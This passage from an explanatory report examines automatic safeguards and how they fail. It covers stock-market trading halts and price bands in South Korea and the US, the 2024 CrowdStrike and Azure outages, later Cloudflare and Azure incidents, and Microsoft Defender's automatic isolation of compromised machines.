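The exchange says the brake still protects shares from shocks in the futures market, though it is open to changing the rule. The United States dropped its version in 1999. Lee also quotes an economist, Shin Se-don, who thought the July falls were an inevitable correction after shares had overheated.

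### When one market stops before another

Subrahmanyam's paper also considers two linked markets. If only one halts, traders who still need to sell move to the other, and the volatility moves with them. This may have happened in South Korea on 29 July. The exchange halted the Kosdaq, its market for smaller companies, at 12:19. The main market reached its own threshold for a halt at 12:32, while the Kosdaq was still closed, according to NewsTomato's *코스피·코스닥, 또 동반 서킷브레이커…이틀째 거래 중단* (2026).

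Investors who could no longer sell shares in small companies may have sold shares in large ones instead. But both markets had fallen steeply the day before and were falling again that morning, so the main market might have fallen 8% anyway. US regulators avoid this risk by applying one threshold to all stock markets at once.

### Do halts only delay the fall?

Sceptics argue that a halt only postpones a price move that investors have already decided on. If so, prices should keep falling after the market reopens. The table compares the threshold with the day's closing figure for the four US halts and four South Korean ones. The Korean closing figures come from *하루 만에 상승폭 다시 반납한 코스피… 올해만 5번째 서킷브레이커* (문, NewsTomato and 김, 2026).

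| Day | Time of halt | Threshold | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 9 March 2020 | 9:34 a.m. | 7% | 7.6% |
| US, 12 March 2020 | 9:35 a.m. | 7% | 9.5% |
| US, 16 March 2020 | 9:30 a.m. | 7% | 12.0% |
| US, 18 March 2020 | 12:56 p.m. | 7% | 5.2% |
| South Korea, 23 June 2026 | 2:33 p.m. | 8% | About 10% |
| South Korea, 26 June 2026 | 12:10 p.m. | 8% | Over 5% |
| South Korea, 28 July 2026 | 10:13 a.m. | 8% | 10.8% |
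| South Korea, 29 July 2026 | 12:32 p.m. | 8% | 6.0% |

The index ended below the threshold on five days and above it on three, a split that chance alone would often produce. The table does not support the idea that halts reliably stop a fall, and it offers little support for the idea that the fall always resumes.

The KOSPI touched 9,000 in late June and was at about 4,200 on 23 November, so the Korean halts did not hold prices up over those months. But a halt isn't meant to change what shares are worth. If companies' prospects have worsened, prices ought to fall, and a rule that prevented this would be harmful.

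A fairer test is whether halts make prices overshoot less. If panic or a lack of buyers pushes prices too low, they should rebound soon afterwards, and a useful halt should make that rebound smaller. The KOSPI fell about 10% on 23 June despite a halt and recovered over the next two days. The halt may have failed to prevent an overshoot, or better news may have arrived. The index fell again on 26 June, and neither explanation accounts for this well.

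A halt can also help without changing where the index closes. A fund might use the 20 minutes to find cash, for example, so that its broker doesn't have to sell its holdings. To measure this benefit, regulators would need records of margin calls, failed payments and forced sales, and they should weigh it against the losses of people who needed to sell and could not.

### The missing day without a halt

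Nobody can observe how China's stock market would have behaved on 7 January 2016 without the trading-halt rule. Comparing days with halts to other days doesn't solve this, because halts happen only on the worst days, which would have looked worse even without a halt.

Days when an index just missed the threshold make a better comparison. A 7.9% fall in Seoul is much like an 8.1% fall, except that only the larger one triggers a halt. With enough days close to the threshold, researchers could estimate how a halt affects later trading. But ten halts in a year is a small sample, and several came within days of each other in the same sell-off.

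Researchers can't use the near misses to measure the magnet effect, because it operates before the halt. Traders feared being locked in just as much on a day when the fall stopped at 7.9% as on a day when it reached 8%. Researchers instead need data from a period when the rule didn't exist, as Jian and colleagues had, and must assume that nothing else important changed.

*An Experimental Study of Circuit Breakers* (Ackert, Church and Jayaraman, 2001) compared nine small laboratory markets, some with no interruptions, some with temporary halts and some in which a large price move closed the market. The rules made no difference to how far prices strayed from the assets' true value, but the threat of closure led participants to trade earlier. The participants were students trading for small sums. Funds with loans to repay have far more to lose from being locked in, so the experiment may well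 understate the rush to trade. The result gives regulators choosing thresholds a reason to be more wary of a rule that closes the market for the day than of one that pauses it for 15 minutes.

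## Pauses in single products: 6 May 2010 and 24 August 2015

Exchanges can also stop trading in one product, such as a share or a futures contract, while the rest of the market stays open. On 6 May 2010 one such pause lasted five seconds, and prices then recovered. On 24 August 2015 US exchanges paused single shares and funds 1,278 times, and many funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. The rules were similar, but in 2015 much less of the surrounding market had reliable prices.

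### Five seconds in Chicago

Share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010 because investors were worried about Greek government debt. At about 2:32 p.m. one trader's automated program began to sell 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts on the S&P 500 that trade on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000, worth some $1.9 billion, according to the regulators' final report as quoted in *The Flash Crash*, a paper in the *Journal of Finance*.

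Other traders bought the cheap futures while selling shares or share funds, which spread the fall to the stock market. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen below 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day.

CME's system then paused the contract for five seconds. The rule, called Stop Logic, guards against a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a set level. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the futures regulator, explain the trigger in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Trading stops if the latest trade would set off a series of these orders and push the price more than six points either way, about half a percent at the time. Unlike a market-wide halt, which follows a fall that has already happened, Stop Logic therefore responds to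 an imminent cascade.

The price rebounded after the pause, even though the program still had more than half of its contracts left to sell at 2:45 and kept selling until about 2:51. A momentary shortage of buyers therefore probably mattered more than the size of the order, and CME built the pause for that kind of shortage. But this was a single pause, and nobody knows whether the buyers would have come back without it.

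A joint advisory committee concluded that the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. That seems right, because five seconds is enough time for trading programs to respond but not for people.

### Shares that traded for a cent

Most shares fell and recovered with the index. About 86% of US-listed securities fell less than 10% from their 2:40 p.m. price, but the other 14% fell further, and some traded for one cent.

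The one-cent trades were possible because market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, had to quote both a buying and a selling price. Some did so with "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent, which they never expected anyone to accept. Once the real buyers had withdrawn, an order to sell at any price could be filled at the stub quote. Stop-loss orders added to this selling. Trades against stub quotes continued between 2:45 and 2:55, after the futures pause, because no rule halted trading in these shares across all exchanges.

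The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a volatile share. It applied only on the NYSE, so impatient sellers could send their orders to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. Some market participants told the regulators that this made the price falls worse, while others said the mechanism had attracted buyers and reduced the falls. The preliminary report did not resolve the disagreement.

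Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) were the worst affected. An ETF holds a basket of assets, often the shares in an index, and investors trade the fund like a single share. ETFs made up about 70% of the securities whose prices fell by 60% or more and whose trades the exchanges later cancelled.

### Price bands for each share

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a first remedy, a five-minute pause in trading a share on all US exchanges if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The pause began only after the bad trades had taken place, and one mistaken trade could trigger it. On 31 May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called limit up–limit down, according to its *Investor Bulletin*. The new rule sets a price band for each share and blocks trades outside that band.

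The exchanges' committee that runs the rule describes it in its *Annual Report for 2025* (LULD Plan Operating Committee, 2026). The reference price is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. It changes at most every 30 seconds, and only if the new value differs by at least 1%. The band extends 5% above and below this price for large companies and the more heavily traded funds, and 10% for most others. Low-priced shares have wider bands, and some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day.

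A large company's share with a reference price of $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues if buyers take the offers at that price or the sellers withdraw them before the countdown ends. Otherwise, the share's home exchange pauses trading in it everywhere for five minutes, then reopens it with an auction. The same happens if the highest bid reaches $26.25.

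Because the reference price follows the market, the band stops sudden falls but lets slow ones continue. If trades are evenly spread, a five-minute average lags the price by two and a half minutes. A share that loses 1.5% a minute is then about 4% below the average, or about 5% below the reference price if that price is due for an update. At that rate, the share can lose more than a third of its value in half an hour without a pause. The rule is deliberately designed this way so that a share can still reach a new value.

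### The morning of 24 August 2015

Monday 24 August 2015 began with heavy selling after falls in China. SEC staff reconstructed the day in a research note whose main findings appear in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. SPY, the most heavily traded S&P 500 fund, serves as a measure of the market here:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:25 | S&P 500 futures reach their 5% limit and stop for five minutes |
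| 9:30 | Regular trading begins, with SPY down 5.2%, but many NYSE shares do not open |
| 9:35 | SPY has been down as much as 7.8%, and the NYSE has opened 38% of its S&P 500 companies |
| 9:40 | SPY is back above its opening price |
| 9:45 | The NYSE has opened 86% of its S&P 500 companies |

The NYSE was slow because it sets some opening prices partly by hand, especially on volatile days. Other exchanges opened automatically at 9:30.

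On 24 August 2015, 1,058 of the 1,278 pauses were in 327 exchange-traded products (ETFs and similar securities), an average of more than three each, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016). The other 80% of such products had none. About 19% of ETFs fell by 20% or more, far more than the index fell. One adviser's stop-loss orders, set to sell clients' funds after a 15% fall, sold them at losses of about 30%. By midday most prices had returned to their pre-opening levels.

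### How a fund loses its price

Dealers normally keep an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings. If the fund trades below that value, they buy it and sell the shares it holds, which closes the gap. Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, explained in a speech covered by Markets Media's *SEC Eyes Limit Up / Limit Down Tweaks* (2016) that dealers can do this reliably only if the market for the holdings works.

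Suppose shares making up 40% of a fund's value have not opened, and a dealer fears they are worth 20% less than their last price. The fund could be worth 8% less than its value at last prices, so the dealer lowers the bid by 8%. Someone who has to sell at once accepts that bid or a lower one.

The limit up–limit down pauses caused only a small part of this uncertainty about holdings. Only 220 pauses were in securities other than exchange-traded products, whereas five minutes after the opening the NYSE had not yet opened trading in 62% of its S&P 500 companies. These shares were trading on other exchanges, so dealers had some prices, but these were less reliable than usual.

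Late openings cannot fully explain the discounts either. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings On SEC’s Aug. 24 Data Dump*, cites the SEC staff's finding that a Nasdaq-100 fund had as large a discount as an S&P 500 fund, even though it held no NYSE-listed shares and its holdings had opened on time. Order books were also thin. In the opening minutes, the volume of orders for exchange-traded products near the current price was more than 90% below normal, while trading volume was several times higher than normal.

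In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that both the jump in volume and the withdrawal of buyers and sellers contributed to the pauses. ETFs that moved closely with the S&P 500 were more likely to pause. This is consistent with either a shortage of reliable prices for S&P 500 shares or a rush to sell anything tied to the index.

Another automatic rule may have hindered the dealers. US rules restrict short selling, the sale of borrowed shares, after a share's price falls steeply. Dealers use short selling to lock in the gap between a fund's price and the value of its holdings. That morning the restriction applied to companies making up more than 37% of the S&P 500's market value. Nadig doubts that it contributed to the trouble.

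### Paused on the way back up

About 60% of the pauses came while prices were rising from their lows, according to Nadig. A recovery could trigger a pause just as a new disturbance could, because the rule's reference price came from the disturbed market.

A fund that had not yet traded was especially exposed. Global X, a fund company, explains that the rule at the time set such a fund's first reference price at the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer. If a fund worth $100 opened with a bid of $30 and an offer of $100, its reference price was $65. With a 10% band, nobody could buy it for more than $71.50.

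The reopening procedure then made a second pause likely. The auction after a pause had its own price limits, which *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (Federal Register, 2016) gives as 3% either side for securities above $50. The auction price became the new reference price, and the climb began again:

| Pause | Upper band that stops the price | Highest possible reopening price |
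|---|---|---|
| First | $71.50 | $73.65 |
| Second | $81.01 | $83.44 |
| Third | $91.78 | $94.54 |

The band includes $100 only after the third pause. By then, trading in the fund has been paused for at least 15 minutes, and anyone who sold between pauses got too little. The actual price recovery may have been slower, because NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists wider reopening limits among the fixes made after that day.

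Pauses that interrupted a price's return to a sensible level were falsely triggered. Some traders also thought the pauses were too short. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes one view that five minutes did not give the underlying markets time to settle, so exchanges soon had to stop thinly traded products again. A longer pause would have given those markets more time, but it would not have corrected a wrong reference price.

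The market-wide halt also relied on stale prices. The official S&P 500 index used only prices from each share's home exchange, so if the NYSE had not yet opened a share, the index used Friday's closing price. The index never fell more than 5.2%, so the 7% halt was not triggered, even though SPY's holdings were down 8% at prices from all exchanges. A halt would have stopped all trading at once and given the NYSE time to open its shares, but it might also have frozen a market that recovered within minutes.

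### Stopping together and stopping separately

When CME paused the E-mini in 2010, SPY and the 500 underlying shares were still trading. A dealer could work out what the future should cost and have an order ready when trading resumed five seconds later. In 2015 the futures had stopped just before the opening, many shares had not opened on their home exchange, and hundreds of funds stopped and restarted at different times. A dealer trying to value one product from the prices of others often found that some of those had stopped too.

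The effect grows quickly with the number of products. Take a fund with 30 holdings, each of which is stopped for the same share of the morning:

| Each holding is stopped for | Time with all 30 trading, if they stop together | Time with all 30 trading, if they stop at random moments |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 95% | 21% |
| 20% of the time | 80% | 0.1% |

The table shows how a rule that seems mild for one share can leave a fund without a complete valuation for most of the morning. The last column overstates the damage, because dealers can estimate a few missing prices. The pauses on 24 August also weren't random.

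The two days also differed in the news, the time of day and the length of the pauses, so comparing them cannot prove that separate stops caused the harm in 2015. But the one-cent trades of 2010 also suggest that separate stops can cause harm, since the NYSE's brake slowed trading in shares that other exchanges kept trading.

### Repairs to the rule

The simplest fix changed how the first reference price is set. If a fund opens without a trade, the rule now uses the previous day's close. If the $100 fund in the example had closed at $106 on Friday, its band would have run from $95.40 to $116.60, and it would not have needed a pause.

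Markets Media reports that on 19 January 2017 the SEC adopted an amendment requiring other exchanges to wait for the home exchange to reopen a share before they resume trading in it. Previously, they could resume after ten minutes even if the home exchange had not reopened the share. NYSE Arca's filing describes the new reopening auction, in which the pause lasts another five minutes if the price would fall outside the limits or if some orders to buy or sell at any price would go unfilled. Each extension widens the limits by a further five percentage points, but only in the direction of the price pressure.

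This prevents trades at prices that are clearly still moving, but it can keep a product closed for much longer. If the example fund still started from $65, it would need seven extensions before the auction could reach $100, and would stay closed for at least 35 minutes. One long pause is probably better than three short ones with bad trades in between, though dealers who need the fund's price to value something else might disagree.

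### The record in 2025 and the move to night trading

Exchanges paused single securities 10,763 times in 2025, up from 8,787 in 2024, according to the LULD Plan Operating Committee. Prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, and about nine times out of ten no pause followed. The 15-second delay evidently filters out many brief disturbances. The committee saw no need to change the bands.

These figures are weak evidence about another day like 24 August 2015. There were 43 pauses a day on average, mostly in the shares of smaller companies. Fewer than two a day were in exchange-traded products, although these made up 38% of the securities covered. The committee, made up of the exchanges and the brokers' regulatory body, also counts pauses but does not test whether prices were more accurate afterwards.

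The next test will be overnight trading. US exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for the evening of 6 December 2026, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. For most shares, the lower limit is 20% below the official close or the last trade as of 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit is 20% above whichever is higher. A share that closes at $100 and drops to $80 by 7:45 p.m. on bad results can trade between $64 and $120 overnight. If the bands were based only on the close, the share would start the night at its lower limit of $80.

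At night, trading does not pause automatically when a share's price reaches a band. Staff at the home exchange can halt the share, but it then stays closed for the rest of the session. This arrangement is sensible when few people are awake to bring in new orders. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading* (2025), the exchange operator MEMX thought pauses might still help in a few heavily traded shares, where an auction could find a new reference price.

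The futures market has different night rules. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause in S&P 500 futures after a move of more than 3.5% within an hour, and a limit of 7% in either direction for the whole night. In a steep overnight fall, the futures could be stuck at their limit while SPY kept falling towards a band almost three times as wide. Dealers would then have to value SPY without a futures price that could move freely, as they did just before the opening on 24 August 2015. The exchanges plan to replace the temporary bands once they have data on overnight trading, and they should coordinate the permanent ones with CME's limits.

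## Security defences that caused outages: CrowdStrike and Azure in July 2024

The trading pauses of August 2015 followed the rule, and the exchanges then had to fix the rule itself. In July 2024, by contrast, two cyber-defences with sound strategies caused outages. On 19 July the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a detection rule that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. On 30 July a defence against flood attacks stopped an attack and, an hour later, disrupted Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing service. It makes sense to send out new detection rules quickly and to divert hostile traffic; the faults were in how the systems did these things and how much they affected at once.

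### Two ways to update a sensor

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, puts a program called a sensor on each of a customer's computers. The sensor watches what other programs do and can block them. Customers authorise this when they install it, and also authorise CrowdStrike to change the sensor's rules for recognising an attack. Regulators and grid engineers usually take months to change a trigger, but CrowdStrike sent out 10 to 12 rule updates a day, according to testimony in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025).

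CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two channels for updates. New versions of the sensor software went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own machines, then to early adopters and finally to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules, which the company calls Rapid Response Content, went through an automated check and then to all customers in a single release, which customers had no way to delay.

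The reason was speed. Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified, said the company aimed to observe, decide and act faster than its adversaries, and to use an attack it had stopped at one customer to protect all the others. Intruders spread so quickly that a rule arriving days later does little against a new technique.

CrowdStrike also regarded the rules as configuration data rather than code, and had never put them through its release process for code. The rules are technically data, but a bad data file can crash a computer as easily as bad code can, because the sensor reads the rules inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error stops the whole machine.

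### The twenty-first field

In February 2024 CrowdStrike released a sensor version that could detect attacks on the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages. The rules for detecting these attacks had 21 fields to compare with activity on the machine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024).

The mismatch did no harm at first because every early rule had a wildcard in the twenty-first and last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing value. On 19 July CrowdStrike released two new rules, one of which required a specific value in that field. When the sensor looked for a twenty-first entry in a list of 20, it read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

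Several checks could have caught this:

| Check | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of the new sensor version | All 12 test cases had a wildcard in the last field |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule matched any value |
| Four earlier rules in live use, March and April | All had a wildcard in the last field |
| Automatic validation of the new rules on 19 July | The validator assumed that the sensor would supply 21 values |

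The first three checks had the same gap, so passing all three was hardly better evidence than passing one. Redundant relays that share a flawed rule have the same problem. The validator compared the new rules with the written definition, which described the code incorrectly. Nobody had loaded these rules into a real sensor before sending them to customers.

### Why repair needed hands on each machine

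CrowdStrike released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them 78 minutes later, at 05:27. By then they had reached 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals cancelled operations and some emergency call systems failed. At the House hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell cited the insurance company Parametrix's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses.

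Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but did little for those that had. The sensor starts while Windows is still loading, so that it can catch malicious programs that also start early. An affected computer therefore tended to crash each time it restarted, before it could download a correction.

To repair a laptop, someone had to start it in a reduced mode and delete the file. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CrowdStrike System Outage* lists more steps for servers that run as software in a data centre. An administrator had to detach the server's virtual disk, back it up, attach it to a healthy server, delete the file and then move the disk back. One congressman at the hearing said that rural offices could have waited days for someone who could do the repair.

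CrowdStrike introduced an automated repair method on 22 July, and Meyers said most of the recovery happened after that. By 29 July about 99% of the sensors were online again, which was within the normal week-to-week variation.

### How a flood attack works

In a flood attack, or distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, thousands of computers send a service so much traffic that it has no capacity left for real users. One common form exploits how internet connections begin. Normally, a computer sends a short opening message (a SYN), the server replies and reserves some memory, and the computer confirms. The attackers send huge numbers of SYNs and never confirm, so the server fills up with half-open connections.

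The usual defence diverts traffic for the target through machines that filter it. They drop packets that look hostile, limit how fast any one source can open connections, and may wait to reserve memory for a connection until the sender confirms it. Legitimate traffic continues to its destination. When the attack ends, traffic returns to its direct route.

In 2021 Azure's automatic defences handled a DDoS attack of 2.4 terabits per second from about 70,000 sources, according to ITPro's *Microsoft mitigated 'largest ever' 2.4Tbps DDoS attack*. The attack came in short bursts that each reached terabit volumes within seconds, too fast for people to respond by hand.

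### A failure after the attack

On 30 July 2024 a flood of connection requests hit several sites of Azure Front Door, the network that receives web traffic for Microsoft and its customers at nearly 200 locations. Microsoft first said an error in its defences had "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it" (The Stack, 2024). Help Net Security's *Microsoft* (2024) gave the same account and added Microsoft's correction two days later.

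Microsoft's preliminary review (tracking number KTY1-HW8), which Workspot's *Azure Network Infrastructure* (2024) reproduces in full, gives a different account. The attack lasted from 10:15 to 10:45 UTC, and the automatic defence stopped it with minimal effect on customers. The outage began at 11:45, while the defence was returning traffic to its normal route. In the terms of Section 1, the trigger and the action worked, but the release failed.

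The release failed because of two faults. First, a local power cut had prevented the control system from reaching one European site, so the site could not update its routes and traffic within Europe continued to pass through the filtering system. This would have done no harm alone, because the filtering system had enough capacity for that traffic. But some network devices also lacked a setting that should have kept the diversion within the region, so traffic from outside Europe began to reach the filtering system too.

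Suppose the filters could carry 100 units of traffic and Europe sent 70. Another 50 units from elsewhere would bring the total to 120, and a sixth of the traffic would be lost. Many programs retry immediately when a connection fails, which adds to the load. Microsoft advises customers to have their programs wait longer after each failed attempt.

Microsoft's monitoring registered the trouble within two minutes, but finding the cause took much longer. *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), a copy of Microsoft's response timeline, gives the steps:

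| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:47 | The team that runs Azure's web portal notices slower service |
| 12:10 | Engineers trace the problem to one site in Europe |
| 12:55 | They confirm the congestion and start to reroute traffic |
| 13:58 | Most customers have normal service again |
| 16:15 | Engineers find a device that still attracts traffic after an order to stop |
| 16:58 | They have the control system repeat the order, but cannot reach the device |
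| 17:50 | They begin to remove the device from the network |
| 19:32 | The removal is complete |
| 19:43 | Service is back to its earlier level |

For most of the eight hours, only a small share of connections were still failing. Engineers had the authority to override the device, but their command went through the same control system as the automatic command and failed in the same way. An override needs a separate route to the equipment to work when the automatic controls fail.

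SecurityWeek, citing the BBC, reported that the outage affected water utilities, courts and banks. Without the defence, the attack might have caused an outage an hour and a half earlier, so the incident is not a reason to leave floods of traffic to human operators.

### What each remedy would have changed

CrowdStrike now releases detection rules in stages, as it already did with its software. The rules go first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, then to other customers. Customers can also delay or refuse the updates. Engineers have added a check to keep the sensor from reading past the end of the list, and tests that put a specific value in every field.

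Microsoft added the missing network setting soon after the outage. It also planned to get better at detecting wrong settings and at monitoring filters that still carry traffic after the control system has lost contact with them. The preliminary review does not mention a rehearsal in which engineers cut off one site under heavy traffic and then end the diversion, although that test is the most likely to have exposed the fault.

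| Remedy | Effect on the CrowdStrike fault | Effect on the Azure fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limits the crashes to the first group | Little, since the wrong setting did nothing until a site was cut off | Later groups wait for protection |
| Customer control over timing | Spares customers who chose to wait | None, since Microsoft controls the routing | Customers who wait have older rules |
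| Realistic tests, including under load | Finds the missing value | Could reveal the congestion | Time, and some risk to live traffic |
| Automatic withdrawal | Works if the machine can restore its old rules by itself | Needs a working link to the site | The machine loses its newest protection |

Staged release would have greatly limited the outage on 19 July. The sensor crashed the next time Windows reported a message between programs, so a test group would have shown the fault almost at once. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines, at most about 85,000 would have crashed.

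Releasing software in stages is less effective against faults that stay dormant. CrowdStrike had released the sensor software this way, but the missing value went unnoticed for almost five months.

### What a delay costs

A rough calculation shows when staging is worth the wait. Let *f* be the chance that an update crashes every machine it reaches, and *N* the number of machines. Let *h* be the number of machines that attackers break into because the update came late, and *k* the cost of one break-in compared with one crash. If the first group is small and reveals the fault, staging pays when

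*fN* > *kh*

At 11 updates a day, CrowdStrike would send about 40,000 in ten years, and Meyers said it had not had such an incident in the previous decade, so we assume *f* is 1 in 40,000. Releasing each update to all 8.5 million machines at once would then cause an average of about 210 crashes per update. If a break-in is 50 times as bad as a crash (an invented figure), staging does less harm on average as long as the delay leads to fewer than about four extra break-ins per update.

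Most updates probably meet that condition easily, because few of them stop an attack already under way. Crashes that happen together also do more harm than the same number spread over years, since a hospital can work around one broken computer but not hundreds. Both points favour releasing updates in stages. But an update against a fast-spreading attack could fail to meet the condition, so a company needs a faster process for real emergencies.

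The rule that caused the outage was a poor candidate for urgent release. According to CrowdStrike's preliminary review, it was meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques. Neither of the company's reports suggests that a delay of a few hours would have harmed customers.

Letting customers choose when to update also has drawbacks. Meyers told the hearing that customers who wait risk missing the latest information on threats, and that CrowdStrike cannot overrule their choice even in an emergency. The Center for Internet Security's *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* warns that a sensor with paused updates still works but becomes less effective over time. Customers who wait also rely on others to go first. If every hospital and airline chose the last group to update, the earlier groups would contain few machines like theirs and might not reveal a fault that affects them.

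Azure Front Door's customers face a similar delay. Microsoft says a change to their settings, including firewall rules, can take up to 20 minutes to spread "for added safety". An earlier version of Microsoft's page gave the figure as 45 minutes. A customer who adds a rule to block an attacker may have to wait 20 minutes for it to work everywhere. If the rule is wrong, the correction has to queue behind it, so the two changes can take about 40 minutes.

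### Should the sensor run in the kernel?

Some of CrowdStrike's competitors argue that security companies should send such updates to programs outside the kernel, where an error would crash one program rather than the whole computer. Meyers replied that a sensor needs kernel access to monitor everything on the machine, block attacks, and detect when an intruder tries to switch it off.

The last point matters because a sensor that an intruder can disable gives little protection. It justifies keeping some of the sensor in the kernel, but doesn't show that the part that interprets several new rules a day has to be there. CrowdStrike says it moves functions out of the kernel as Windows makes this possible, though it expects that much work remains.

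Swalwell noted at the hearing that another security company, Symantec, had crashed its customers' computers with a faulty update in 2007. Symantec then moved code out of the kernel, released updates in stages, and built a mechanism that restored computers to a working state after an error. Any of these measures would probably have made the 2024 outage much smaller.

### Similar failures since

In late 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites, made much the same mistake twice. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its network failed for about two hours and ten minutes on 18 November, and that a failure on 5 December affected 28% of the applications behind it for about 25 minutes. According to InfoQ (2026), both outages followed changes that were meant to improve security or the detection of automated visitors and that spread across the whole network almost at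 once.

On 5 December, Cloudflare engineers were rolling out a security protection and switched off an internal testing tool that got in the way. Cloudflare explains that this second change went through a system that reaches every server within seconds, and that it triggered a dormant bug. The company was already reviewing that system because of the November outage. Cloudflare had a gradual process for releasing software, as CrowdStrike did, but not for changing settings.

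Cloudflare then made releasing changes in stages its top priority, with health checks between stages and automatic withdrawal of a change if something goes wrong. In spring 2026 it announced that it had finished the work that would have prevented both outages. The work included new procedures for emergencies in which staff have to bypass the normal safeguards.

A faulty defensive update can also leave a computer running without its protection. In August 2026 Microsoft broke Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, while trying to fix a newly discovered security hole, according to CNews' *Microsoft поломала штатный антивирус Windows, пытаясь закрыть в нем опасную «дыру»* (2026). Windows Central's *Microsoft Defender is crashing on some PCs, but there is a fix* reports that a bad update disrupted scans on some computers. Such a fault does less harm at first than a crash of the whole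 computer, but users are less likely to notice it.

Hale (2026) reports in *'You do increase the risk of something going wrong'* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned people in November 2026 to prepare for mass outages to become normal.

Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes two incidents in September 2026 that show how much depends on the design of automatic recovery. In one, on 29 September, a surge of requests in Sweden used up the connections that one service needed to reach its database. An automatic check found that copies of the service could not connect, and restarted them. The problem was real, but restarting was the wrong response because it could not free enough connections and left fewer copies to handle the load, so more of them failed the check. Service recovered almost six hours after the incident began, once engineers had changed the check so that it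 no longer depended on a remote connection.

The next day, a staged release failed. Microsoft had paused system updates for a group of network gateways, which link customers' networks to Azure. When the pause expired, many of the updates resumed within a short time and overloaded the service that supplies the gateways with their settings. Some gateways lost their connections. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they restored the last working settings from their own storage, and all were connected again by 22:36 UTC. Engineers finished repairing the overloaded service at 02:15.

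The gateways could recover because they kept a safe copy locally and could use it without the failing service. CrowdStrike's crashed machines had no such fallback in 2024. A local fallback also creates a security risk, because an intruder who can make a sensor fail might force it back to older rules that miss the attack. Designers can limit the risk by allowing only recent versions and alerting a person whenever a machine reverts.

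Microsoft planned to make paused updates resume in stages by the end of October 2026. It expects to finish better health checks for the gateways in March 2027 and stronger protection against overload in June.

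## Automatic containment of intruders in company and industrial networks

Faults in two defences caused the outages of July 2024. Automatic containment can do harm even when the software has no fault, because it disconnects a machine or an account that somebody may need at that moment. The case for containment depends on how often it picks the right target, how much harm a wrong choice does and how soon a person can undo it.

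### One alert, from detection to release

Defender, Microsoft's security software for companies, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. According to Microsoft, Defender combines signals from computers, accounts and email into a single incident, identifies the machines and accounts the attacker controls, and contains them. It can disable an account, or leave it active but block it on protected computers. It can also isolate a computer from the network, or block the address of a device that doesn't run Defender.

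Automatic isolation is a recent addition. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that it was still in preview in May 2026 and covered only employees' workstations. Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch a second program from the attacker's server.

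| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The second program runs, and two detection engines raise alerts within the same second |
| 09:25:02 | Defender selects isolation as the response |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts |
| 09:25:28 | The computer loses every connection except the one to Defender |

The sequence took 128 seconds, including 102 for Defender's decision. QNET's security staff did nothing in that time, and Microsoft saw no malicious activity afterwards. Microsoft, which sells Defender, chose the case and supplied the figures, and the timing starts at the first alert. According to Microsoft's timeline, the employee opened the file between 8:30 and 9:22, but its list of attack techniques puts this at about 9:23. The intruder may therefore have had anything from a few seconds to almost an hour before the first alert.

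Defender acts only above a set level of confidence. Microsoft says that at least 99% of Defender's containment actions respond to real attacks. It calculates this figure from its customers' data, using its own experts and models to determine which attacks were real. The figure does not cover attacks that Defender missed. New detectors first run in an audit mode and then go out to customers in stages.

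An analyst who opens the incident sees a yellow banner and a list of what Defender has contained, and can release each machine or account from there. Microsoft warns that releasing one too early may let the attacker resume. Isolation also ends automatically after a set time, even if no one releases it.

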